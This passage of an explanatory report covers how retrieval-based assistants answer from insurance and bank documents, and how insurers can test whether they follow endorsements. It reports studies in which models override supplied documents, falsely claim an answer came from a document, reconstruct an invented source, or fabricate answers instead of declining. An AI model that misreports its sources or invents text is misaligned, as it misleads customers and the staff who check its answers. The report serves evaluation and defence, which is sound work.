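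The customer asks how long they can be away from home. Keyword search finds clause 7 but misses the endorsement, which doesn't contain "away" or "home". Embedding search could easily miss it too, because nothing in the endorsement concerns travel or empty houses. Reranking cannot help if the endorsement never reaches the shortlist. The model receives only clause 7, answers "60 days" and cites the clause. The answer is faithful to the clause but wrong for this customer. An employee who checked the citation would find 60 days there and might assume the answer was correct.

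Linking the endorsement to clause 7 when it enters the store prevents this error. Whenever a search for this customer returns clause 7, the system adds the endorsement, so the model also receives the change from 60 to 21. Supplying the whole policy would also work, but only if the customer's file includes the endorsement. The insurer could instead make the model's task easier by preparing a combined text with the new number. However, a typing error in that text would put a wrong contract term in every answer that relies on it, so staff should keep the originals and check the combined text against them. A regular report of endorsements without links would catch many omissions before a customer notices them.

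### How the errors combine

Search errors and reading errors add up. Suppose the right passages arrive for 95% of questions, and the model answers correctly in 97% of those cases. Assuming that no answer is right without the passages, the share of right answers is

0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, or about 92%.

Out of 10,000 questions, 785 receive wrong answers. The search causes 500 of these errors and the model's reading causes 285, so a model that read perfectly would still answer only 95% of questions correctly. The best search of the financial rulebooks found the right passages 77.4% of the time. At that rate, even perfect reading would give correct answers to only about 77% of questions.

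The assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because a model can guess correctly without the passages. If it guessed correctly half the time, the total would rise to nearly 95%. But the supplied documents would not support those extra answers, so a firm that wants faithful answers should not count them as successes.

An average can also hide worse results for customers with endorsements. If their questions need two passages, and the search independently finds each one 95% of the time, it finds both only about 90% of the time. The share of right answers then falls to about 88%. If the clause is reliably linked to its endorsement, the search returns the endorsement whenever it finds the clause, and the share for these customers rises back to 92%.

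## Making the model answer from the document

A model can receive both clause 7 and the endorsement and still answer "30 days". It scores every possible next word using the prompt and its parameters. The endorsement raises the score for "21", but if most policies in the training text allow 30 days, the parameters raise the score for "30". If the parameters have the stronger effect, the model answers "30 days" and may even cite the clause it contradicts. "Override" here means that parametric knowledge prevails over a supplied document.

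### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six leading models of the time on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each question without a document to learn the model's own answer. They then changed the answer in the source document and asked again with that document in the prompt. To change the answers, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from plausible to absurd ("Blob Lawnface" for Bob Green).

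The table covers the cases in which the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Followed the document | Kept its own answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

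Wu and colleagues counted following the document as an error in these cases because the altered facts were false. With a contract, following the document is correct, since the limit is whatever the document says. Claude Opus had the best overall accuracy of the six models in the study, but it also kept its own answer most often, which would have made it the riskiest for reading an unusual policy.

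When the document was right and the models' own answers were wrong, the models followed the document 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own answers 4% to 7% of the time. The documents in these cases were unaltered, and the models had probably learned their wrong answers less firmly.

The models followed a document less often when its value was further from the answer they gave without it. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but returned to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For each rise of ten percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

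The study deliberately included far more conflicts than would arise in everyday use, and each question asked for a single fact. The models it tested are also long out of date.

### Newer models

Newer models follow a single document that contradicts their parametric knowledge almost every time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. In one condition, a sentence with a false answer came just before the question. In another, the model first answered from parametric knowledge, then saw the false sentence later in the conversation.

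| Model | Followed the sentence, no earlier answer | Followed it after giving its own answer | Same, best-known subjects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) also found little override. They had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) turn short structured facts, some true and some false, into sentences. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged only 0.05 points lower on the false facts. Individual failures still occurred. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote the true year, 1620, despite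 an instruction to preserve every value exactly. Restating a fact is easier than answering a question about it, so an insurance assistant may be less faithful than these results suggest.

Smaller models do worse. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for a bank to run on its own computers. The models averaged 74.7 points out of 100 with ordinary passages but 60.3 with passages that contradicted well-known facts.

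Studies' results may differ partly because researchers alter passages in different ways. Jeripity Venkata compares two older experiments. In one, researchers replaced only a name in a passage, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent throughout, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A policy can be inconsistent in the same way as the passages in the first experiment. If the insurer changes a limit from 60 days to 21 in a combined text but leaves in an example saying that a six-week holiday is covered, the example supports the wrong answer.

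All these experiments used encyclopaedia facts or everyday knowledge. A model has no memory of an individual customer's policy, only a tendency towards common policy terms, which may be weaker or stronger than its memory of who directed a film. An insurer therefore has to measure override on its own documents.

### Conditions that favour override

The results suggest that a model is more likely to override the document when the usual answer is very common in the training text and when the document's answer is far from it. A three-day limit, for example, is far from the usual 30 days, but a 21-day limit is not.

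Models also have trouble following documents about facts that change over time. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of this failure, ahead of how well known the fact was. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite, but with questions about stable facts. Interest rates and tax thresholds change often, so models may be less likely to follow documents about them.

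*Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts have little effect on tasks that need little knowledge but substantially impair tasks that need a lot. Copying the limit from the endorsement should therefore be safer than deciding whether the burst pipe is covered, which also requires knowing how endorsements, limits and claims work.

Adding passages can make a model less likely to follow the correct one. In cases where Claude Opus's own answer was wrong, it followed a correct document 90.1% of the time, but only 77.8% when Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question. Earlier work that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that when passages disagree, models tend to follow the one that matches their training. If the booklet said 30 days and the endorsement 21, the booklet and what the model learned in training would both support the wrong number.

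### Instructions and prompt layout

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the standing instruction. Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge. On 100 questions, all five followed the document essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge instead, with the same document still provided, they followed it only 6% to 71% of the time.

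The first result is less impressive than it looks, because four of the five models already followed a single document at least 96% of the time without the instruction, and only Llama had much room to improve. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, telling models to treat the data as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012 points.

To compare the influence of the instruction and the passage, Lee and colleagues reversed the instruction in one test and swapped in an unrelated passage in another. They then measured how far each change moved the model's scores for the passage's answer and for the answer it had memorised. In the median model, changing the passage had about seven times the effect of reversing the instruction. Insurers need the instruction when the passage and the model's memory disagree, and it had the most effect in those cases.

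A badly worded instruction can make a model less faithful to the document. One ClashEval prompt told GPT-4 to use its "reasonable judgment" based on its knowledge of the subject, and the model followed documents less often, especially when it was confident in its own answer. A prompt that begins "You are an experienced underwriter, so use your judgement" might have the same effect.

The system can prevent some conflicts by labelling each passage in the prompt with its title, its date and what it overrides, and by leaving out passages irrelevant to the question. Earlier answers can also cause conflicts. Suppose a customer first asks how long homes can usually stand empty, and the assistant answers "30 days" without a document. That answer is still in the conversation when the customer asks about their own policy, as in the condition where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99.1% to 85.1%. The insurer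 can supply the policy with the first question, or leave the assistant's earlier answers out of the prompt, although without them the assistant may misunderstand a follow-up such as "and what about theft?"

### Quoting the clause first

The system can also require the model to quote the relevant text before it reaches a conclusion. A model predicts each word from everything before it, including its own output. Once it has written out "In clause 7, replace 60 with 21", the number 21 stands immediately before the point where it must state the limit. For the burst pipe, the required order might be:

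1. Quote the clause that sets the limit.
2. Quote any endorsement that changes it.
3. State the limit that results.
4. Compare it with the 25 days in the question and give the verdict.

A quotation is also better evidence than the model's account of its sources. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gave models a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, and they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the document with an irrelevant one but left the answer in place. The models still reported that the answer had come from the document, but when asked to quote it, they quoted the irrelevant one. A model's claim that it used the policy is therefore nearly worthless as a check, but software can compare a quotation with the original.

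Software should make that comparison every time. When the researchers removed the document, one model, Qwen3-32B, sometimes reconstructed one from its own answer. Checking for an exact text match against the supplied passages would catch such invented text with very little computation.

The experiment supports quotation as a check, but it did not test whether quoting first makes conclusions more accurate. A model can quote a clause accurately and still misread it, as Westlaw's tool misread the case on loan collateral. Quoting also makes answers longer, so they take more time and cost more. The system can hide the quotations from customers who do not want them.

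### Training on contradictions

Developers can train a model to follow documents that contradict common knowledge. They replace the answer in a passage with a different one and reward the model for giving the replacement. The memorised answer is always wrong in these examples, so the model can improve only by using the passage.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training greatly affects whether a model answers from the document. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave several models questions with altered passages. Two FLAN-T5 models trained to follow instructions gave the passage's answer 71% to 73% of the time, compared with only 10% to 12% for two LLaMA models without that training. The comparison is imperfect because the FLAN-T5 training had included the original version of the same questions.

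An insurer that trains a model on its own booklets could make the model less likely to answer from the document. Hundreds of examples with a 60-day limit would teach the model that 60 is the normal answer, and the number would remain in its parameters after the booklet changed. The training examples should instead vary the limit at random, so that the model doesn't learn to expect any one figure. The insurer also needs a model whose parameters it can adjust, people who can prepare the examples, and new tests after each change.

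### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes how software picks the next word and leaves the model itself alone. Shi and colleagues run the model twice, once with the document and once without, and amplify the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with document − a × score without document

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and at a = 0 the model behaves as usual. The correction lowers the score of a word that scores highly even without the document, because the document contributes little to that score.

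Suppose the model is about to state the limit in the unoccupied-home example, with a = 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Next word | With document | Without document | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21" | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| "30" | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.1 |

The ordinary method would choose "30", which scores 2.4 against 2.0 for "21". After the adjustment, "21" scores higher, at 3.0 against 2.1. If these were the only two candidates, the adjustment would raise the probability of "21" from about 40% to 71%, using the standard conversion from scores to probabilities. In this example, any a above about 0.15 changes the choice.

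Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries and a = 1 for questions with altered passages. On those questions, the largest LLaMA model they tested improved from 9.6% to 37.7%, but it still failed on most of them.

The correction can also damage answers that were already right. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it added 7.8 points on passages that contradicted common knowledge and cost 2.1 points on ordinary ones, where it spoiled 7.1% of the answers that the models would otherwise have got right. On these figures, the method raises the average only if conflicts make up more than about 21% of questions:

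2.1 / (7.8 + 2.1) ≈ 0.21

An insurer whose policies mostly follow the market could therefore lose accuracy overall. Doubling the strength increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

Lee and colleagues reduced this damage by comparing the full prompt with two altered versions and setting the strength of each comparison separately. One version reversed the instruction, and the other used an unrelated passage. Their method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but turned 3.7% of right answers into wrong ones. It also runs the model three times for every word, compared with twice for the original method.

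Both methods need access to the model's token scores. A bank has these for a model it runs itself, but a vendor may supply only a few or none for a hosted model. Neither method can make up for a failed search. If the model receives only the booklet, the correction pushes it more firmly towards 60.

### Rules for abstaining

Small models often fail to abstain even when instructed to. Lee and colleagues told their six models to reply "unknown" when a passage lacked the answer, but the models did so only 44.1% of the time when given such passages. The new decoding method raised this to 50.0%.

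Training works better when it includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained models on pairs of passages, one sufficient to answer the question and one not. On questions that require several facts, this reduced the share of unanswerable questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 56.6% to 18.1%, while the share of answerable questions it declined rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. Training it with only insufficient passages for these questions made it decline 95.6% of the answerable ones.

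The tradeoff depends on how many questions the documents can't answer. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 questions, 900 of which can be answered from its documents. At the rates above, paired training would cut unsupported answers from about 57 to 18 and raise needless refusals from about 59 to 95. The insurer would avoid 39 unsupported answers but needlessly send 36 or 37 more customers to staff. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs the insurer more than a phone call, as it usually does when a claim is at stake.

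Clear rules help staff judge whether an abstention was right. The assistant could abstain when no clause addresses the question, when a clause refers to a page that is missing from the prompt, or when two clauses conflict and no rule determines which prevails.

### A second check before the answer appears

A separate check can block an unsupported answer before anyone reads it. Usually another language model, or the same one with a new prompt, checks whether the passages support the draft. *FaithLens* (2025) reproduces a prompt that requires the model to show the supporting evidence but lets it accept statements that the document only "strongly" implies. That standard suits news summaries, but for a time limit or an interest rate, an insurer should require the figure itself to appear in the passages.

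Simple software can do part of this work. The table below gives the expected, rather than measured, results of each kind of check when the model has received both clause 7 and the endorsement.

| Draft answer | Is the text similar to the passages? | Do its figures appear in the passages or the question? | Does a second model find support for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cover stops after 30 days." | Passes | Blocked | Probably blocked |
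| "Cover stops after 60 days." | Passes | Passes | Probably blocked |
| "Cover stops after 21 days, so day 25 is covered." | Passes | Passes | Probably blocked |

The second model is the only check that can catch all three errors, but it also has parametric knowledge. *Task Matters* warns that this can systematically bias models that evaluate answers, so a checker trained on text from the same market might accept "30 days" as reasonable. How well such models score faithfulness needs to be tested. No check of this kind can detect an endorsement missing from the prompt.

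### The Singapore banks' handbook

The Association of Banks in Singapore's handbook on generative AI describes how banks can arrange such checks around a model. Its cover says May 2025, but the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* gives the publication date as 24 March 2026. Ten banks contributed, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan, and it draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI at member institutions. A bank that adopted its main controls for a document assistant would handle a question roughly like this:

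1. An input check screens the question and may reject or rephrase it.
2. The model receives the relevant documents with instructions to cite sources and express uncertainty where appropriate.
3. A verification tool screens the draft, with separate instructions for each kind of unwanted output.
4. A relevancy tool compares the draft with the source data and flags anything that seems unrelated.
5. Depending on the results, the system refuses the question, generates a new answer or adds a qualification.
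6. The user sees the answer with links to the sources and can report an error.

The handbook suggests measuring relevancy by semantic similarity, a software-calculated score of how close two texts are in meaning. This can catch an answer about the wrong product, but it is a poor test of contract terms. "Cover stops after 21 days" and "Cover stops after 30 days" differ only in the number of days, so they would score as nearly identical. A bank should add an exact check of figures, dates and names.

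A new answer generated in step 5 may repeat the error if a common market term caused it, so the system should pass the question to a person after one or two failed attempts. Adding a qualification such as "please check your policy" is an even weaker response, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not expect customers to double-check a chatbot's answer.

The handbook recommends more human review as the risk rises, from checking random samples to checking every output. It also suggests a procedure for contacting users to correct wrong answers. For example, a customer who was wrongly told "60 days" needs to hear about the mistake before leaving home.

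The handbook rates prompt design and filtering as less complex to implement, human review as moderately complex, and changes to the model itself as more complex. It therefore reserves fine-tuning for the riskiest or most complicated uses. The handbook does not report how many errors each control catches. The Association of Banks in Singapore has since published a companion guide on validating these controls, according to its *AI & Data Management* page.

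### When following the document does harm

A strictly faithful assistant repeats the document's errors. If a typing error turned the endorsement's 21 days into 210, the assistant would tell customers they could leave home for almost seven months. Jeripity Venkata points out that models which nearly always follow documents are easy to correct but also easy to mislead. *Task Matters* concludes that blindly making a model follow the document and trusting only what it learned in training can both do harm.

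A higher rule can also override a valid document. Suppose a state law prohibits insurers from ending water damage cover before a home has stood empty for 30 days. The endorsement still sets the limit at 21 days, but the customer whose pipe burst on the 25th day is covered. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests models on problems of this kind, using contracts in which a language model has rewritten a clause so that it contradicts state or national law. The rewriting instructions require that model to work out which jurisdiction applies first, and a policy given to an assistant may also leave the jurisdiction unclear.

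These reasons justify looking for conflicts, but not letting a model settle them from memory. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this. They had the model answer with and without the document, then used whichever answer had the higher probability relative to others of its kind. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer against a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. An insurer has far fewer faulty documents than that experiment did, so it would gain less from the method, and the model would still override correct documents more often.

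When a clause conflicts with the law, the better solution is for legal staff to add the statute to the document store and link it to the clauses it limits, as they would link an endorsement to the booklet. The assistant can then cite the statute for the 30-day minimum.

When the document seems to be wrong, the system can report the disagreement and still give the document's answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that asks the model for both its own answer and the document's, and examines the case more closely when the two differ. The model sees the document before giving its own answer, so the document may influence that answer. Asking for the model's own answer in a separate request, without the document, would avoid this. It would also keep that answer out of the main conversation, where it could make the model more likely to override the document.

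In the unoccupied-home example, the separate request returns 30 days, but the endorsement sets 21. The assistant should still tell the customer "21 days" and quote the endorsement, and an employee should get a note that the term is unusual. Most of these notes will be false alarms, because insurers write endorsements to depart from the usual terms. Staff can check each endorsement once and record that its wording is intentional, so the same alarm does not return with every question. If the assistant finds a statute that contradicts the clause, it should tell the customer that the two conflict and pass the question to someone who can decide which applies.

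## Writing the test questions

An insurer can test whether its assistant follows endorsements by asking it questions with known answers. Each set of questions should test one use of the assistant. Customers planning a trip and claims handlers assessing a burst pipe ask different questions about the same policy, so an assistant that does well with one group may do badly with the other.

### Collecting questions and answers

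The best questions are ones that people have really asked. Before launch the assistant has no logs, but the insurer can use call-centre records, searches in an older tool and a staff pilot, after removing personal details. Real questions contain spelling mistakes, missing words and everyday terms that an expert would tidy up. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) added all three to questions about companies' annual reports and found that replacing financial terms with everyday language lowered scores most.

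Experts then write the correct answer to each question and record the clause that supports it. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) did this for questions about US companies' public filings. The team recruited 20 people with finance experience, and a senior analyst checked 10% to 20% of each person's work every week. An insurer should also record the version of the clause and the date the question concerns.

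A second expert should answer some of the questions without seeing the first expert's answers. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of insurance claim decisions, four claims experts did this for about a tenth of the cases. They matched the reference answers on 94% of individual rule judgments, and the experts in each pair agreed about 91% of the time. If two experts read a clause differently, the insurer should settle its meaning or drop the question so that the assistant doesn't lose marks for an ambiguity in the policy.

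### Five types of question

A sample of real questions will contain few hard cases, so experts need to write more of them. The table applies the five types to the unoccupied-home example, with the customer away for 25 days.

| Type | Test | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ask whether the policy covers a pipe that bursts on day 25 | Not covered, citing clause 7 and the endorsement |
| Unanswerable | Remove clause 7 and the endorsement, then ask again | The documents do not settle the question |
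| Superseded version | Date the endorsement 1 March and the burst pipe in February | Covered, because the 60-day limit still applied |
| Conflicting clauses | Add a second endorsement of the same date that sets 45 days, with no rule on which prevails | Report the conflict and pass the question to a person |
| Altered clause | Change the endorsement's 21 to 40 | Covered |

An unanswerable question works best when paired with an answerable version that includes the text needed to answer it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* tested 39 models this way, and most answered too readily when the text was absent. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, answered 28% of the unanswerable versions in its ordinary mode but 57% when it reasoned at length first. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 32% to 17%. An insurer should therefore test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

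When a test question involves a superseded version of a text, the old and new versions must lead to different answers on the date in question. A small difference can be enough. In one example, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which tests models on related EU laws, raised a reporting threshold from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) and added an invented decision. The altered passage then supported a wrong answer.

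Testers also need to check that conflicts are real. Under the guidance in *Better Call CLAUSE*, reviewers confirm that an edit contradicts specific text elsewhere in the contract, and consider whether it affects substantive rights, obligations or financial terms. The booklet's 60 days and the endorsement's 21 days would not count as a real conflict, because the endorsement clearly prevails.

### The altered-clause test

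An altered-clause test changes a term in a document and checks whether the answer changes with it. For the unoccupied-home example, a tester would proceed as follows:

1. Copy the policy into a separate test store, so that no customer can receive an altered term.
2. Ask whether the policy covers a pipe that bursts after 25 days away, and record the verdict and the limit stated.
3. Change 21 to 17 in the endorsement, update the search index and ask again in a new conversation.
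4. Change 17 to 40 and repeat.

The results depend on where the assistant gets its limit.

| Source of the limit | Endorsement says 21 | Endorsement says 17 | Endorsement says 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The endorsement | Not covered (21 days) | Not covered (17 days) | Covered (40 days) |
| The market's usual term | Covered (30 days) | Covered (30 days) | Covered (30 days) |
| The booklet alone | Covered (60 days) | Covered (60 days) | Covered (60 days) |
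| A memorised answer | Not covered (21 days) | Not covered (21 days) | Not covered (21 days) |

When the limit rises to 40 days, an assistant that follows the document changes its verdict from "not covered" to "covered". If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on the number in the clause. The tester needs limits both above and below 25 days, because an assistant that always assumes 30 days gives the right verdict at 40, and one that always repeats 21 gives the right verdict at 17. Checking the limit the assistant states, as well as its verdict, exposes both errors.

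The tester has to keep the edited policy consistent. In tests on medical cases, *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows several edits to a record when other parts of it repeat or contradict the changed fact. If the policy's summary page still lists 21 days after the edit, the question accidentally becomes a test of conflicting clauses.

Some edits should not change the answer. For example, the tester could reword the endorsement as "the limit in clause 7 is 21 days instead of 60" without changing its meaning. Without such paraphrases, a tester could mistake an assistant that changes its answers at random for one that follows the document. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that a system responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases but only 69% of edits that changed the meaning.

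It also helps to ask each question without the policy. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid clauses in contracts and had models predict what the clauses provided. Accuracy was 88% when the models saw the rest of the contract and 68% when they saw only its title. When the contracts were altered, accuracy fell to 60%. A model can therefore answer many contract questions from knowledge of usual terms. If the assistant gets an ordinary question right without the policy, that question is weak evidence of faithfulness, and an altered version would be a better test.

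When an answer stays the same in the altered-clause test, the tester has to check the passages the model received to tell whether the search or the model was the cause.

A changed answer is good evidence that the assistant used the clause in that test, but it may still ignore other clauses. The test also can't always show where the original answer came from. Suppose the real policy sets the limit at 30 days, and the assistant correctly switches to 40 after an edit. Its original "30" may still have come from the document, from parametric knowledge, or from both. The test measures only faithfulness, so an assistant could pass every version even if many of the policies it searches are outdated.

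Models may also treat a strange document differently from a real one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet faithfully reported only 66.7% of official-sounding documents that made a conflicting claim. When it reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 10.3%, and the model often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. A limit of 17 or 40 days is unlikely to cause this, but a limit of 9,000 days might.

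### What public benchmarks have measured

A benchmark is a published test set for comparing models on the same questions. FinanceBench has 10,231 questions about 40 companies and 361 filings. Islam and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and setup on 150 of the questions and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. GPT-4-Turbo answered 19% correctly when it had to search all the filings, 79% when given the relevant filing and 85% when given the page with the evidence. Llama 2 also answered 19% correctly when searching all the filings, but it got 70% wrong. GPT-4-Turbo got 13% wrong and declined to answer most of the questions.

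Better search has since removed most of this gap. In *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini could search repeatedly, look for terms within a filing and open specific parts of it. It answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, close to the 94% it achieved when given the evidence page. Traditional RAG scored 24%. The new method used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

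*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) is closer to an insurer's needs because it tests how models handle faulty or surprising passages. It includes about 2,400 unanswerable questions, 1,500 with conflicting passages and 1,000 with passages that contradict common knowledge, such as a claim that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the common-knowledge questions correctly from memory, but when given passages that contradicted common knowledge, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to report conflicts lowered its accuracy on normal passages from 90% to 85%, which is a reason to keep plenty of ordinary questions in any test set.

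Those scores are now mainly of historical interest because most newer models follow a contradictory passage far more often. The results in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* suggest that newer models don't do so for every kind of document.

FailSafeQA, a benchmark by Kamble and colleagues, tests 24 models on 220 cases from annual reports. The researchers reworded questions, added scanning errors to the reports, replaced reports with irrelevant ones, or left them out. OpenAI's o3-mini handled poor wording and scanning errors best but fabricated information in 41% of the cases where it should have declined. Palmyra-Fin, made by the researchers' own company, Writer, best balanced handling those flaws with declining when it should. Most models did worse with a missing report than with an irrelevant one, so an insurer should also test what happens when a document fails to load.

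InsClaimBench is the closest of these benchmarks to the unoccupied-home example. It contains 3,780 invented car, property and health claims in 375 families. Within each family the facts change but the policy rules stay the same, as if the customer had been away for 15 days instead of 25. Six models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. When a changed fact should have altered an intermediate judgment, such as whether an exclusion applied, the models got the new judgment wrong 29% to 40% of the time after judging the original case correctly.

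Small error rates also add up within a claim. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. With about 23 rules per claim, independent errors would produce a similar result:

0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the cases, which could have given it an advantage. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write them instead, no model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.1 percentage points.

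*FinFIRST* (2026) contains 123 financial research tasks written by experts. Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of the individual criteria but passed only 69.1% of the tasks under the strict standard. Across all models, 17.5% of the attempts that reached a correct answer lacked a complete chain of evidence. Without supporting clauses in the test set, those attempts would have counted as full successes.

| Benchmark | Material | Size | Types covered |
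|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | US company filings | 10,231 questions | Ordinary |
| FaithEval | General-knowledge passages | About 4,900 questions | Unanswerable, conflicting, altered |
| FailSafeQA | US annual reports | 220 cases | Ordinary, unanswerable |
| InsClaimBench | Invented insurance claims | 3,780 cases | Ordinary, plus altered facts |
| FinFIRST | Financial research tasks | 123 tasks | Ordinary |

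None of the five focuses on superseded versions, so an insurer will have to write those questions itself.

### Leaked questions and scores that do not transfer

Most researchers use the 150 FinanceBench questions that anyone can download. Patronus AI, which published the benchmark, licenses the full set. A model may therefore have learned the open questions and their answers in training, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

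Developers can try to keep test material out of training data. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models with specialist data, describes checking the training text for runs of 13 words or word pieces that also appear in test questions. This check would miss a paraphrased question. For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), experts focused on documents published in 2024 or later, after most models' training data ended. That protection weakens as companies release models with newer training data.

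An insurer's own questions can leak too. A developer who adjusts the prompt until the system passes every test question has fitted it to those questions, and it may still fail new ones. The insurer should keep a second set that the developers never see. *Bad Genius* (2026) divides the open FinanceBench questions in a similar way, reserving some for certification. The altered-clause test is less vulnerable because the tester can choose a new number each time.

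Even an accurate public score applies to a particular combination of model, tools and documents. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) asked for specific financial figures in 500 questions. Claude Opus found 90.8% of the figures when it could query structured data, but only 19.8% with web search alone. Accuracy can also vary with the type of insurance. On InsClaimBench, Kimi K2.6 decided 86.8% of car claims correctly but only 69.9% of medical ones.

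Public financial benchmarks also tend to use polished documents. FinanceBench uses the filings of listed companies, and each question concerns a single company. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) adds 999 items from 209 documents, all of them banks' financial statements. Neither source resembles a household insurance booklet that a one-line endorsement overrides. Scores on public benchmarks are therefore most useful for choosing which models to try.

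### How many questions are enough

Suppose the assistant answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of how high the true failure rate could be, but only when there are no failures. With three failures in 300 questions, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. At that rate, three or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time.

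| Questions | Failures | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

The first row applies if the insurer divides 300 questions equally among the five types. Even if the model answers all 60 altered-clause questions correctly, its error rate on that type could still be almost 5%. Published comparisons also have wide margins of error. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of financial tasks, reports an accuracy of 67% for GPT 5.5 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the 95% intervals overlap (59% to 75% and 47% to 66%).

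The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of those the assistant will receive. Experts choose hard cases on purpose, so the insurer should report results on those cases separately from results on the sample of real questions. The people who approve the system should decide how low the limit must be.

Questions about the same clause are not independent, because one fault can make them all fail. Ten differently worded questions about the unoccupied home may all get the wrong answer, "60 days", if the endorsement has no link to clause 7, and may all pass if the link works. Either way, the tester learns little more from ten questions than from one.

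A standard formula estimates how many independent questions a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number about each clause, and r measures how strongly results for the same clause are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 300 questions about 30 clauses, ten for each, and r = 0.5, the set is equivalent to about 55 independent questions. If the model then fails none of them, its error rate could still be up to about 5.3%. If r = 1, the set is equivalent to 30 questions, and the limit rises to 9.5%. An insurer can't estimate r from a test without failures, so a cautious one would count clauses instead of questions.

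Repeating a question has the same weakness. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked each model about 30 points in contracts under four conditions, three times each, for a total of 360 judgments per model. The repeats show how stable the answers are, but the test still covers only 30 points. They also revealed changes that the totals concealed. When the form of the request changed, Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of its 90 answers but gained only one correct answer overall.

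An insurer learns more from asking one question about each of 300 clauses than from asking ten questions about each of 30. The three versions of the altered-clause test, with limits of 21, 17 and 40 days, should count as one case, which the assistant passes only if it answers all three correctly.

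## Scoring the answers

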